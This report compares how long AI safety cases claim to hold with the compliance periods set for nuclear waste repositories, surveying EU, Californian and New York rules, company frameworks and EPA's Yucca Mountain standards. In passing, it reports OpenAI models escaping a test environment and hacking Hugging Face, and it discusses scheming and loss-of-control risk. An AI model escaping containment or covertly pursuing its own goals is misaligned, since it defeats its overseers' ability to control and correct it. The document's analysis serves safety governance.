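# How Long an AI Safety Case Should Claim to Hold, and on What Evidence

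## What a safety case is and what it means for one to hold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases before major decisions, such as whether to build or open a facility, and a regulator or another reviewer judges whether the argument is good enough. Since about 2024, AI companies, governments and academics have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The argument always concerns the future, because the system keeps running after reviewers approve it. How long the argument should hold, and what evidence could support it for that long, are fairly new questions for AI. Regulators of radioactive waste have faced them for decades, because they license facilities that must stay safe for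 hundreds of thousands of years.

Safety cases grew out of accidents. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. Regulators in these industries set goals and left operators to show how they met them, partly because detailed rules lag behind a fast-changing industry. That is also why the idea appeals to people who work on AI.

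### The four parts

An early and influential statement for AI came from Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They divide a safety case into four parts:

- Objectives define "safe enough". In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- Arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The usual one for AI so far is an inability argument: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, or if someone tried to use it for that. For more capable models a developer would have to argue that controls would stop the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have vouched for it.
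- Evidence is the observable material underneath, such as tests of dangerous capabilities, reports from outside experts who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how much the model will improve after release.
- Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. It covers what the system is, who can use it and how, which later changes the case allows for, and for how long the case applies.

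A safety case's time limit is part of its scope. Buhl and colleagues give "valid for two years" as an example, and their illustration also includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in the model's abilities. The time limit appears alongside other assumptions, such as that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

A safety case holds at a given moment if its argument is sound and the system is still within the case's scope. It can fail in two ways. The argument may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the tests missed an ability the model already had. Or the argument may have been right when the developer made it, but the conditions it relied on are no longer met. A time limit guards mainly against the second kind of failure, though a scheduled review can also reveal the first.

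Safety engineers have objected to the way AI researchers borrowed the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most AI safety cases are made at deployment, whereas engineers in other industries begin the case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to fly because of a long series of engineering decisions that reduced the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. A developer who tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and declares it safe has left out most of what an engineer would expect. Habli and colleagues add that researchers working on frontier AI tend to judge a model's capabilities without reference to any particular setting where it will be used.

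The first objection is partly about emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues do describe the safety case as a living document that developers should start during design and keep up to date after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but call the treatment brief. Both objections matter more when the safety case makes a claim about the future. A test result shows how a model behaved under the conditions of the test, while a reason built into the design, if there is one, gives some ground for expecting the same behaviour next year. And if the argument never mentions the setting in which the model is used, it is hard to tell when a change in that setting means the argument no longer holds.

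It is less clear whether AI developers could supply what the engineers want. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute judged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, because every method for controlling them rested on open scientific questions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, still treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Even in the older industries, there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede this and cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, after which a review found that preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

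### How far the claim reaches and when someone must check it

A safety case's claim period is easy to confuse with its review interval. The claim period is how long the system will be safe, according to the case. The review interval is the time after which someone must check and renew the case, whatever its claim period. A trigger is an event that reopens or suspends the case before its review date.

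Suppose a developer argues on 1 January that a model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and will not be able to before 31 December, a claim period of twelve months. The model scores 30 on a relevant test, and experts put the danger line at 60. The developer assumes that better prompting and added tools will raise the score by no more than 2 points a month, to at most 54 by the end of the year. Because that assumption could fail at any time, the developer repeats the test every month with the newest techniques. At the end of March the score is 42, above the predicted maximum of 36. Nothing dangerous has happened, and the model is still well below the line, but at the new pace of 4 points a month it would cross the line in mid-August. The argument no longer supports the claim for the rest of the year, so the developer has to redo the case in April.

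The claim still covered a year, even with monthly checks. If the developer had claimed safety for only a month at a time, nobody would have considered whether the system would be safe in August. It would also be a mistake to leave the case unreviewed for a year because the claim covers a year. The only firm relation between the review interval and the claim period is that the interval cannot be longer, since that would leave some time for which nobody had argued that the system was safe.

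Buhl and colleagues distinguish the two without naming them. They put the time limit in the scope, and say separately that updates could come at regular intervals, in response to triggers such as a new jailbreak, or both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a more recent worked example, with a claim window of three months for an AI system at a company called RobotCorp. A change of the underlying model within that window, say from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, is a trigger, and the updated system does not regain its "merge rights" (permission to add changes to shared code) until someone has validated it again.

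Many AI governance documents have no stated end. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares them with aviation certification, calls this default "implicit permanent validity". By contrast, under DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, a change to a tool ends its approval unless the applicant can show that the change does not affect what the approval relied on. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, and the paper proposes doing the same for AI.

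A stated duration also needs a justification. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that anyone reviewing such a case obtain both its period of validity and the justification for that period. The outside reviewers were worried that the developer would be working to create the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because some of them, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, are also useful in a product. They wanted the case to include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

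### What a repository has to outlast

A repository is a facility, usually deep underground, for the permanent disposal of radioactive waste. The most hazardous waste is spent reactor fuel and what remains after reprocessing it. Much of its radioactivity fades fairly quickly. For example, caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it is left after 300 years. But plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and takes about 240,000 years to fall by the same factor. Because the waste contains plutonium-239 and a few components that last even longer, it has to stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years.

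Closure is when the operators seal the repository and, in effect, leave it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) describes it as the set of actions meant to remove the need for continued active control. Monitoring may continue afterwards, but the safety case must not depend on it, because future societies may be unwilling or unable to continue it. Nor may the safety case rely on archives and warning markers to prevent intrusion for more than a few centuries. Safety has to come from the solid form of the waste, the canisters and backfill around it, and the rock, all of which work without anyone's help. Designers expect some of these barriers to fail. Most planned canisters for high-level waste should last from several hundred to some thousand years, and after that, slow groundwater and the chemistry of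 the surroundings have to hold back what leaks.

Regulators usually measure success by dose, the radiation a person receives. US rules give it in millirem per year, and most other countries use millisieverts (100 millirem is 1 millisievert). The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends designing a repository to expose members of the public to no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year. The average person receives roughly 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The claim period that a regulator sets for a repository is called the compliance period, and in the United States it has reached a million years.

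The Commission warns that after a few generations a calculated dose is no longer directly connected to harm to health, because nobody knows how people will live. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore treats dose limits for the distant future as a means of comparing options. Saying that a repository's safety case "holds" for the year 100,000 means that a dose calculated on agreed assumptions stays under a limit, and is not a forecast of whether anyone will fall ill.

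### Two kinds of uncertainty

Both fields have to deal with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. More evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty. It can also make estimates of aleatory uncertainty more precise, but it can't eliminate that uncertainty.

The speed at which radioactive atoms travel through a particular rock is an epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can narrow the range with underground experiments, although the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that further research sometimes reveals uncertainties the developer had not known about. AI has a similar uncertainty about whether a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill lacks the skill or the testers failed to draw it out. More attempts and better prompts would resolve much of this uncertainty.

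The timing of an earthquake at the repository site is an aleatory uncertainty. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 each year, the chance of at least one over 100,000 years is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If an AI model gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in a million, at random, the same arithmetic gives about a 63% chance of at least one such answer in a million requests, which a popular service can receive in a day. Exposure to chance events grows with time for a repository and with use for an AI system, so a claim period in months is a poor measure of an AI system's exposure unless the developer also states how many people will use it and how much. Reviews mostly help reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the objective has to include enough margin for aleatory uncertainty from the start.

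### Waste decays, AI changes

Nuclear waste is inert and its hazard declines at a well-known rate, but it outlasts every institution that might guard it. Repository developers revise the safety case at each big decision over several decades, from choosing the site to closing it. No one can count on further reviews after closure, when nearly all of the claim period remains.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are just as inert if nobody touches them, but nearly everything around them changes within months. Users find new ways of prompting the model, other companies attach tools to it, and the developer retrains it or opens it to more people. An AI developer is also paid to make its systems more capable, whereas a waste agency doesn't try to make its waste more soluble. However, as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can usually restrict access,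 add a safeguard or withdraw the model. So a repository's safety case has to be right in advance about a period in which nobody may be able to correct it, while an AI safety case concerns a less predictable system that somebody can correct. This contrast is an inference from the two literatures and appears in neither.

People have compared AI with nuclear technology many times, but for other purposes. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this work concerns weapons, and common examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The works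 on domestic safety regulation come closest to safety cases. They cover reactor licensing, accident liability, incident reporting, and a proposal to require AI developers to show that they keep risks below set thresholds.

Hatz's review does not mention waste disposal, and neither does any title in its reference list. One of the 43 works may still mention it briefly, and search terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" were unlikely to find work on waste. Feakins and colleagues do make a small link between the fields by citing, in half a sentence, a Nuclear Energy Agency report on uncertainty in safety cases. Some critics reject nuclear comparisons altogether because AI is software, spreads easily and develops fast. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful where nuclear technology and AI differ, because we learn something by finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail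 for AI.

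## How long AI safety claims are now meant to last

None of the main AI laws or company safety policies of late 2026 states a claim period. They set review dates, and most also name events that should trigger an earlier review. A developer can therefore meet every deadline without saying how long its model will stay safe. Google DeepMind comes closest to stating a period, because it sets an alarm level for its tests that should give warning before a model becomes dangerous, even if that would happen before the next round of tests.

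### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

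A company that signs has to write a framework describing how it handles risk in general, and a Model Report in which it argues that the risks of one model are acceptable. That argument makes the Model Report the nearest thing to a safety case in AI law. The company normally has to finish the report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the claim dates from release.

The Code sets no period for which the risks must stay acceptable, but it requires signatories to think ahead. The Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. According to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, the company must define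 measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached so far, though this estimate concerns future models and not the one in the report.

A company must send the Commission an updated Model Report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must update the report sooner if something has materially undermined the justification. Examples are further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. The company must also assess its framework at least once a year.

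In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the European Code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, the company decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under a test in the Code. OpenAI also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may reveal more capabilities later.

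The exceptions fit poorly with that last point, since a company that looks only for changes in the model may miss new ways of getting more out of it. The six-month rule also covers only a company's most capable models. An older model can drop off the schedule when its successor arrives, even if millions of people still use it, and the company would then revisit its safety argument only after a triggering event. Both consequences follow from the wording, though neither is stated in the Code or in OpenAI's framework.

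### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must also publish a transparency report with a summary of their risk assessments. The claim again dates from release, and the developer doesn't have to renew it, so a model that stays on the market for two years without substantial modification needs only one report.

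SB 53 requires developers to review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have told the office about. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Reporting an incident does not oblige a developer to redo its risk assessment. The law leaves that to the framework, where each developer must describe the criteria that trigger an update.

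Lawmakers left this much open on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. AI changes so fast that regulating early could lock in measures that don't work, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. That is a fair reason not to write a claim period into a statute before anyone knows what a good one would be, but a weaker reason not to ask developers to state their own. Ziosi et al. include the level of detail in the frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and a stated period would be one such detail.

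OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then, its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. Developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year, but the act doesn't specify how long a safety claim should hold. The main difference in timing is that developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

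### What the companies have promised

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve provided for updates to the policy. Nine set out when or how often the company would test its models, and nine gave conditions under which it would halt a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its requirements almost entirely to events. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement against two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if a change in how it offers the model, such as releasing the weights, means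 that the old reports no longer reasonably apply. No fixed date triggers a reassessment. OpenAI reviews its list of dangerous capabilities "periodically", or when it learns something significant.

A threshold of this kind came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and paused some training for two weeks, a step it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI had therefore acted on suspicion alone, about two weeks before it was confident of the answer. Axios also reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the Preparedness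 Framework, the document that defines the threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain something close to an expiry date for test results. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company had to repeat its full assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, or when six months' worth of progress had accumulated in fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower task) and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Under the second condition, a test could go out of date even if the model had not changed. In February 2026, version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover its models together. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain publicly how the model changes the analysis.

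Each Risk Report gives an assessment as of a particular date. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the risk as of July, and METR, which reviewed it in October, tentatively agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low at that time. According to Axios, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. This conditional claim has no end date, but it stops applying if the company stops following the safeguards. Someone therefore has to check that the company is still following them, preferably without waiting three months for the next report.

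Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, the company also sets a lower alert threshold, chosen to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council must review and approve a response plan (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). The company may lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

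In the earlier example, a model scores 30 in January, the danger line is 60, and the score is expected to rise by at most 2 points a month. If the developer tests only every six months and the score actually rises by 4 points a month, the model will score 54 in July. A reviewer who checks only whether the score is below 60 will pass the model, which will then cross the line in mid-August, more than four months before the next test. An alert threshold that allows for six months of expected growth, or 12 points, would be 48. The July score would exceed that threshold, and the developer would have about six weeks to act.

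A score below the alert threshold therefore amounts to a claim that the model will stay below the danger line until the next test, though DeepMind does not describe it in those terms. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models for every three months of progress in fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective computing power. Later versions replaced these figures with a promise to test "regularly". Without a stated interval, an outsider can't work out how long the claim is meant to hold or whether the gap between the alert threshold and the danger line is wide enough.

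| Document | Claim made as of | How far ahead it reaches | Scheduled review | Events that force an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Release of the model | No period; a margin for later improvement and a list of conditions that would end the justification | Model Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; framework every year | Material change in the model or its use, serious incident, better tests |
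| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | No period | Framework every year; summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Substantial modification of the model; criteria that the developer sets in its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | No period | Framework every year | Much as in California |
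| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Date given in the Risk Report | No period; depends on the safeguards staying in place | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Before each release | No period | "Periodically" | Possible crossing of a threshold; a change that makes old reports inapplicable; significant new information |
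| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Before each release | No period; a list of conditions under which the justification may fail | Decision on updating the Model Report every six months; framework every year | Further training, riskier uses, serious incident |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Each round of tests | In effect, until the next round | Tests "regularly"; framework every year | Alert threshold reached; exceptional rise in capability |

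A developer that can't predict the next year may do better to promise a quick response to triggers than to name a date, and customers might mistake a stated period for a guarantee. But many of the triggers in the table only work if somebody is looking for them. A company discovers that "the model's capabilities have materially changed" by testing, and if it tests twice a year, it may discover the change five months late. A stated period also gives reviewers a forecast to compare with each new score. Without that forecast, a score that is rising too fast looks like any other result below the danger line.

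### Safety cases for training runs

Under all of these rules, the main claim covers a model that is about to reach users, or a set of models already in use. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply earlier. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice internally and expected to revise them within weeks.

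*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case for a run is ready, a different member of staff writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. A senior leader is personally responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check that it is true.

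These rules directly address the possibility that an argument was wrong from the start. Writing a dissent takes little effort and can reveal errors that the training team has overlooked, and because each leader has a veto, a single sceptic among them can stop a run. The arrangement is limited because everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Outside reviewers of DeepMind's case on scheming could at least ask for arguments that nobody inside had thought to include.

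The guidelines also have the clearest trigger in any of the documents. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready to pause all the affected runs. Under the European Code, a company that discovers a comparable problem with a released model must instead update its report within a reasonable time. The difference makes practical sense because the developer loses time and computing power when training pauses, while withdrawing a released model also disrupts everyone who depends on it.

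The safety case for a run has no stated claim period, but it stops applying when the run finishes. The developer then needs a new argument for whatever it does with the model next. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and external deployment, and required a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. An argument that a model is safe for a few researchers to study cannot simply carry over to thousands of employees, let alone the public, because the people using the model and the access they give it have changed.

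Reviews between stages can sensibly replace a claim period as long as another stage is coming, but no stage follows release. The last safety case therefore has to hold for the longest time and in the least controlled conditions, and only the six-month decision and the triggers in the Frontier Governance Framework limit how long it stands. The same problem arises when a model stays at an earlier stage for a long time. If staff use a model for eight months before its release, the review done before internal use began may be badly out of date by the time of release.

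Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of time limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He wants a law requiring frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

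The wait would be a minimum delay before anyone relies on a safety claim in this particular use. It would give staff and outside evaluators two or three months to study the model while a mistake was easier to contain. It would not settle how long their conclusions stay valid. If a developer waits 75 days, finds nothing alarming and then uses the model for research over the next six months, the evidence from the wait has to support a claim that covers more than twice as much time. The model's work may also be speeding up the changes that make this evidence out of date. A law could deal with this by requiring a claim period as well as a wait.

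### The complaint against OpenAI

A promise to assess a model's risks has little value if the developer does not carry out or publish the assessment. California's SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules but requires them to follow those rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, where it calls the company's approach exploratory. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing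 a tier for any of these models.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that those assessments have no category for loss of control, the danger that had just become most visible in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

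On the wording of the two frameworks alone, OpenAI has a reasonable defence for leaving out the tier labels but a much weaker one for leaving out an assessment of loss of control. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the second and third tiers of the new framework closely match the High and Critical thresholds of the old one, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in the third tier. OpenAI also promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But in the same document OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and the Preparedness Framework's category for AI self-improvement covers only part of that risk.

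The missing assessment also makes it harder to judge how long the safety claim will hold. A tier shows which dangerous abilities a model has and which it lacks, so outsiders can begin to estimate how soon it might reach the next tier. Without a tier, they cannot tell whether a claim about loss of control was likely to last a year or was already in doubt at release.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general can bring a case. In November, two months after the complaint, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again reported a new model's dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework's three categories.

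## How repository regulators chose a compliance period

No AI rule requires developers to say how long their models will stay safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets radiation limits for American nuclear waste repositories, has had to name a compliance period in its standards and defend it in court. Between 1985 and 2008 it used periods of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and a million years. Federal judges rejected the 1,000-year period in 1987 and, for one site, the 10,000-year period in 2004. Regulators in other countries chose differently for much the same kind of waste, and some set no period.

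### The 1985 standard

EPA's first disposal standard, published in the Federal Register (1985), applied to any American repository for spent fuel and similar waste and had two compliance periods. For 10,000 years after disposal, the total radioactivity that escaped into the surroundings had to stay within set limits. For the first 1,000 years, no member of the public was to receive more than 25 millirem a year to the whole body or 75 to any organ.

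EPA designed the limits on releases to protect the population as a whole. For a repository holding the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel, it based the limits on how much of each radioactive substance it estimated would cause 1,000 early deaths from cancer over 10,000 years, an average of one every ten years. EPA calculated that the uranium ore needed to make the fuel would have caused between 10 and 100,000 deaths over the same period if nobody had mined it. A repository had to have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the limits over the 10,000 years, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times the limits.

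Regulators chose 10,000 years as a compromise between two problems. A shorter period would have made estimates of long-term risk deceptively low, and sites that held their waste well would have looked much like sites that didn't. Over a longer period, major geological changes became likely enough to make the calculations unreliable. EPA's Science Advisory Board agreed that experts could extend their models to 10,000 years "with reasonable confidence". The board also wanted site selection to take some account of later releases, so the Department of Energy, which was to build the repositories, adopted a rule for comparing candidate sites over 100,000 years. A site would still pass or fail based only on the first 10,000 years.

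EPA gave different reasons for applying its limit on individual doses for 1,000 years. It judged that period long enough to make builders use good engineered barriers, such as durable canisters, wherever groundwater flowed through the site, which a much shorter period would not have done. A much longer period would have required them to predict the concentration of radioactive material in every groundwater path, in all directions and at all depths down to 2,500 feet. EPA also thought that at some sites the only sure way to meet the limit for about 10,000 years was to install very expensive barriers, which would hardly reduce the total number of deaths.

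### What the judges objected to in 1987

Several states and environmental groups sued. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the 10,000-year period for releases and sent the 1,000-year period for individuals back to EPA.

Minnesota had argued that a 10,000-year compliance period had no technical or scientific basis. The judges replied that the decision involved many factors nobody could quantify, and that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes scientific judgements at the limits of what is known. EPA had given sensible reasons, and its scientific advisers had supported them.

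The 1,000-year limit failed because EPA considered only the benefit to the population as a whole when it justified stopping at 1,000 years, although it had added the limit to protect the few people living near the repository. A cap on total releases could still leave those people drinking badly contaminated water, and EPA thought they might receive several thousand millirem a year, starting several hundred or several thousand years after disposal. Its own analysis suggested that copper canisters could meet the limit for 10,000 years even at a basalt site, and that some salt sites could meet it without any engineered barriers. EPA had not explained why better protection for the repository's neighbours wasn't worth the cost.

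The challengers also complained that the 1,000-year limit would lapse at about the time EPA expected serious contamination to begin. The judges were "disturbed" that the limit would apparently have no effect on where the Department of Energy put a repository or how well it built one, because every site under consideration was already expected to pass. They did not call a 1,000-year period "inherently flawed", and EPA could have tried to keep it with a better explanation. When EPA reissued the standard in 1993, it protected individuals for 10,000 years.

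### Yucca Mountain and the National Academy of Sciences

By 1992 Congress had made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only candidate for a repository. That year it exempted the site from the general standard and told EPA to write a separate one. The new standard had to be "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which the federal government consults on scientific questions.

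The Academy's committee reported in 1995, and the D.C. Circuit later quoted its findings at length in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The committee found no scientific basis for ending the test of individual risk at 10,000 years "or any other value". It thought the geology of Yucca Mountain would stay stable for about a million years, and that experts could assess most of a repository's physical and geological behaviour over that time. The greatest risk might not come until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, or even later. The committee therefore recommended applying the test at the time of greatest risk, as long as this fell within the period of geological stability.

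Scientists could estimate when the risk would peak and how long the rock would remain stable, but the committee did not claim that science required a compliance period of a million years. It acknowledged that the choice also had "policy aspects" that it had not addressed. For example, EPA might want the same period for other long-lived hazardous materials. The committee also thought that nobody could predict how people would live more than a few decades ahead, or a few hundred years at most. It did not regard this as a reason to stop at 10,000 years, which is already far beyond that limit.

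In 2001 EPA chose 10,000 years anyway, with a limit of 15 millirem a year. It gave five main reasons:

- It used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous materials.
- Its general standard for nuclear waste used 10,000 years for the same types of waste.
- Many repository programmes abroad used 10,000 years.
- A test at the time of peak dose could require a longer period than any radiation regulator had ever applied, while 10,000 years kept attention on things people could control, such as the repository's design.
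- Estimates of people's exposure in the more distant future were very uncertain, partly because nobody knew how the climate and human behaviour would change.

The Department of Energy agreed, and called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Nevada wanted the test to cover the peak dose. EPA required the department to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years and publish it in an environmental impact statement, but set no limit on it.

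Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period. EPA had rejected the Academy's main recommendation and adopted a number the Academy had specifically rejected. The judges said that EPA's reading of the law made sense only if "based upon" meant "in disregard of". Publishing the peak dose did not make up for this, because a repository could not fail the standard because of its peak dose. They added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the time of peak dose and then adjusted the period for policy reasons the Academy had not considered.

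The judges based their decision on the wording of the 1992 law. They did not find that 10,000 years was unsafe, and they did not rule on Nevada's other argument, that the period was arbitrary. Another court had upheld the same period in 1987, when no law tied EPA to the Academy's advice, after reviewing whether EPA had explained its choice. Neither court decided for itself how long a repository should stay safe, since the later case turned on whether EPA had followed an instruction from Congress.

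### A million years with two limits

In 2005 EPA proposed extending the compliance period to a million years, rather than asking Congress to change the law. The dose limit would stay at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and then rise to 350. EPA based the higher figure on the difference in natural radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, the community near Yucca Mountain where doses from the repository would be highest. An extra 350 millirem a year would bring an Amargosa Valley resident's total to about what a Colorado resident already receives.

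Most commenters opposed the figure as too high and unfair to future generations. In *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), EPA reduced the limit for the later period to 100 millirem and dropped a plan to judge that period by the median of the calculated doses. Critics had pointed out that a median can hide a small number of very bad outcomes, and EPA decided to use the mean throughout.

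The 100 millirem figure came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends it as a limit on the public's total exposure to man-made sources, excluding medical treatment and accidents. Some critics objected that one repository should not use up the whole allowance. EPA replied that other man-made sources around Yucca Mountain were negligible, and that it would not speculate about new ones.

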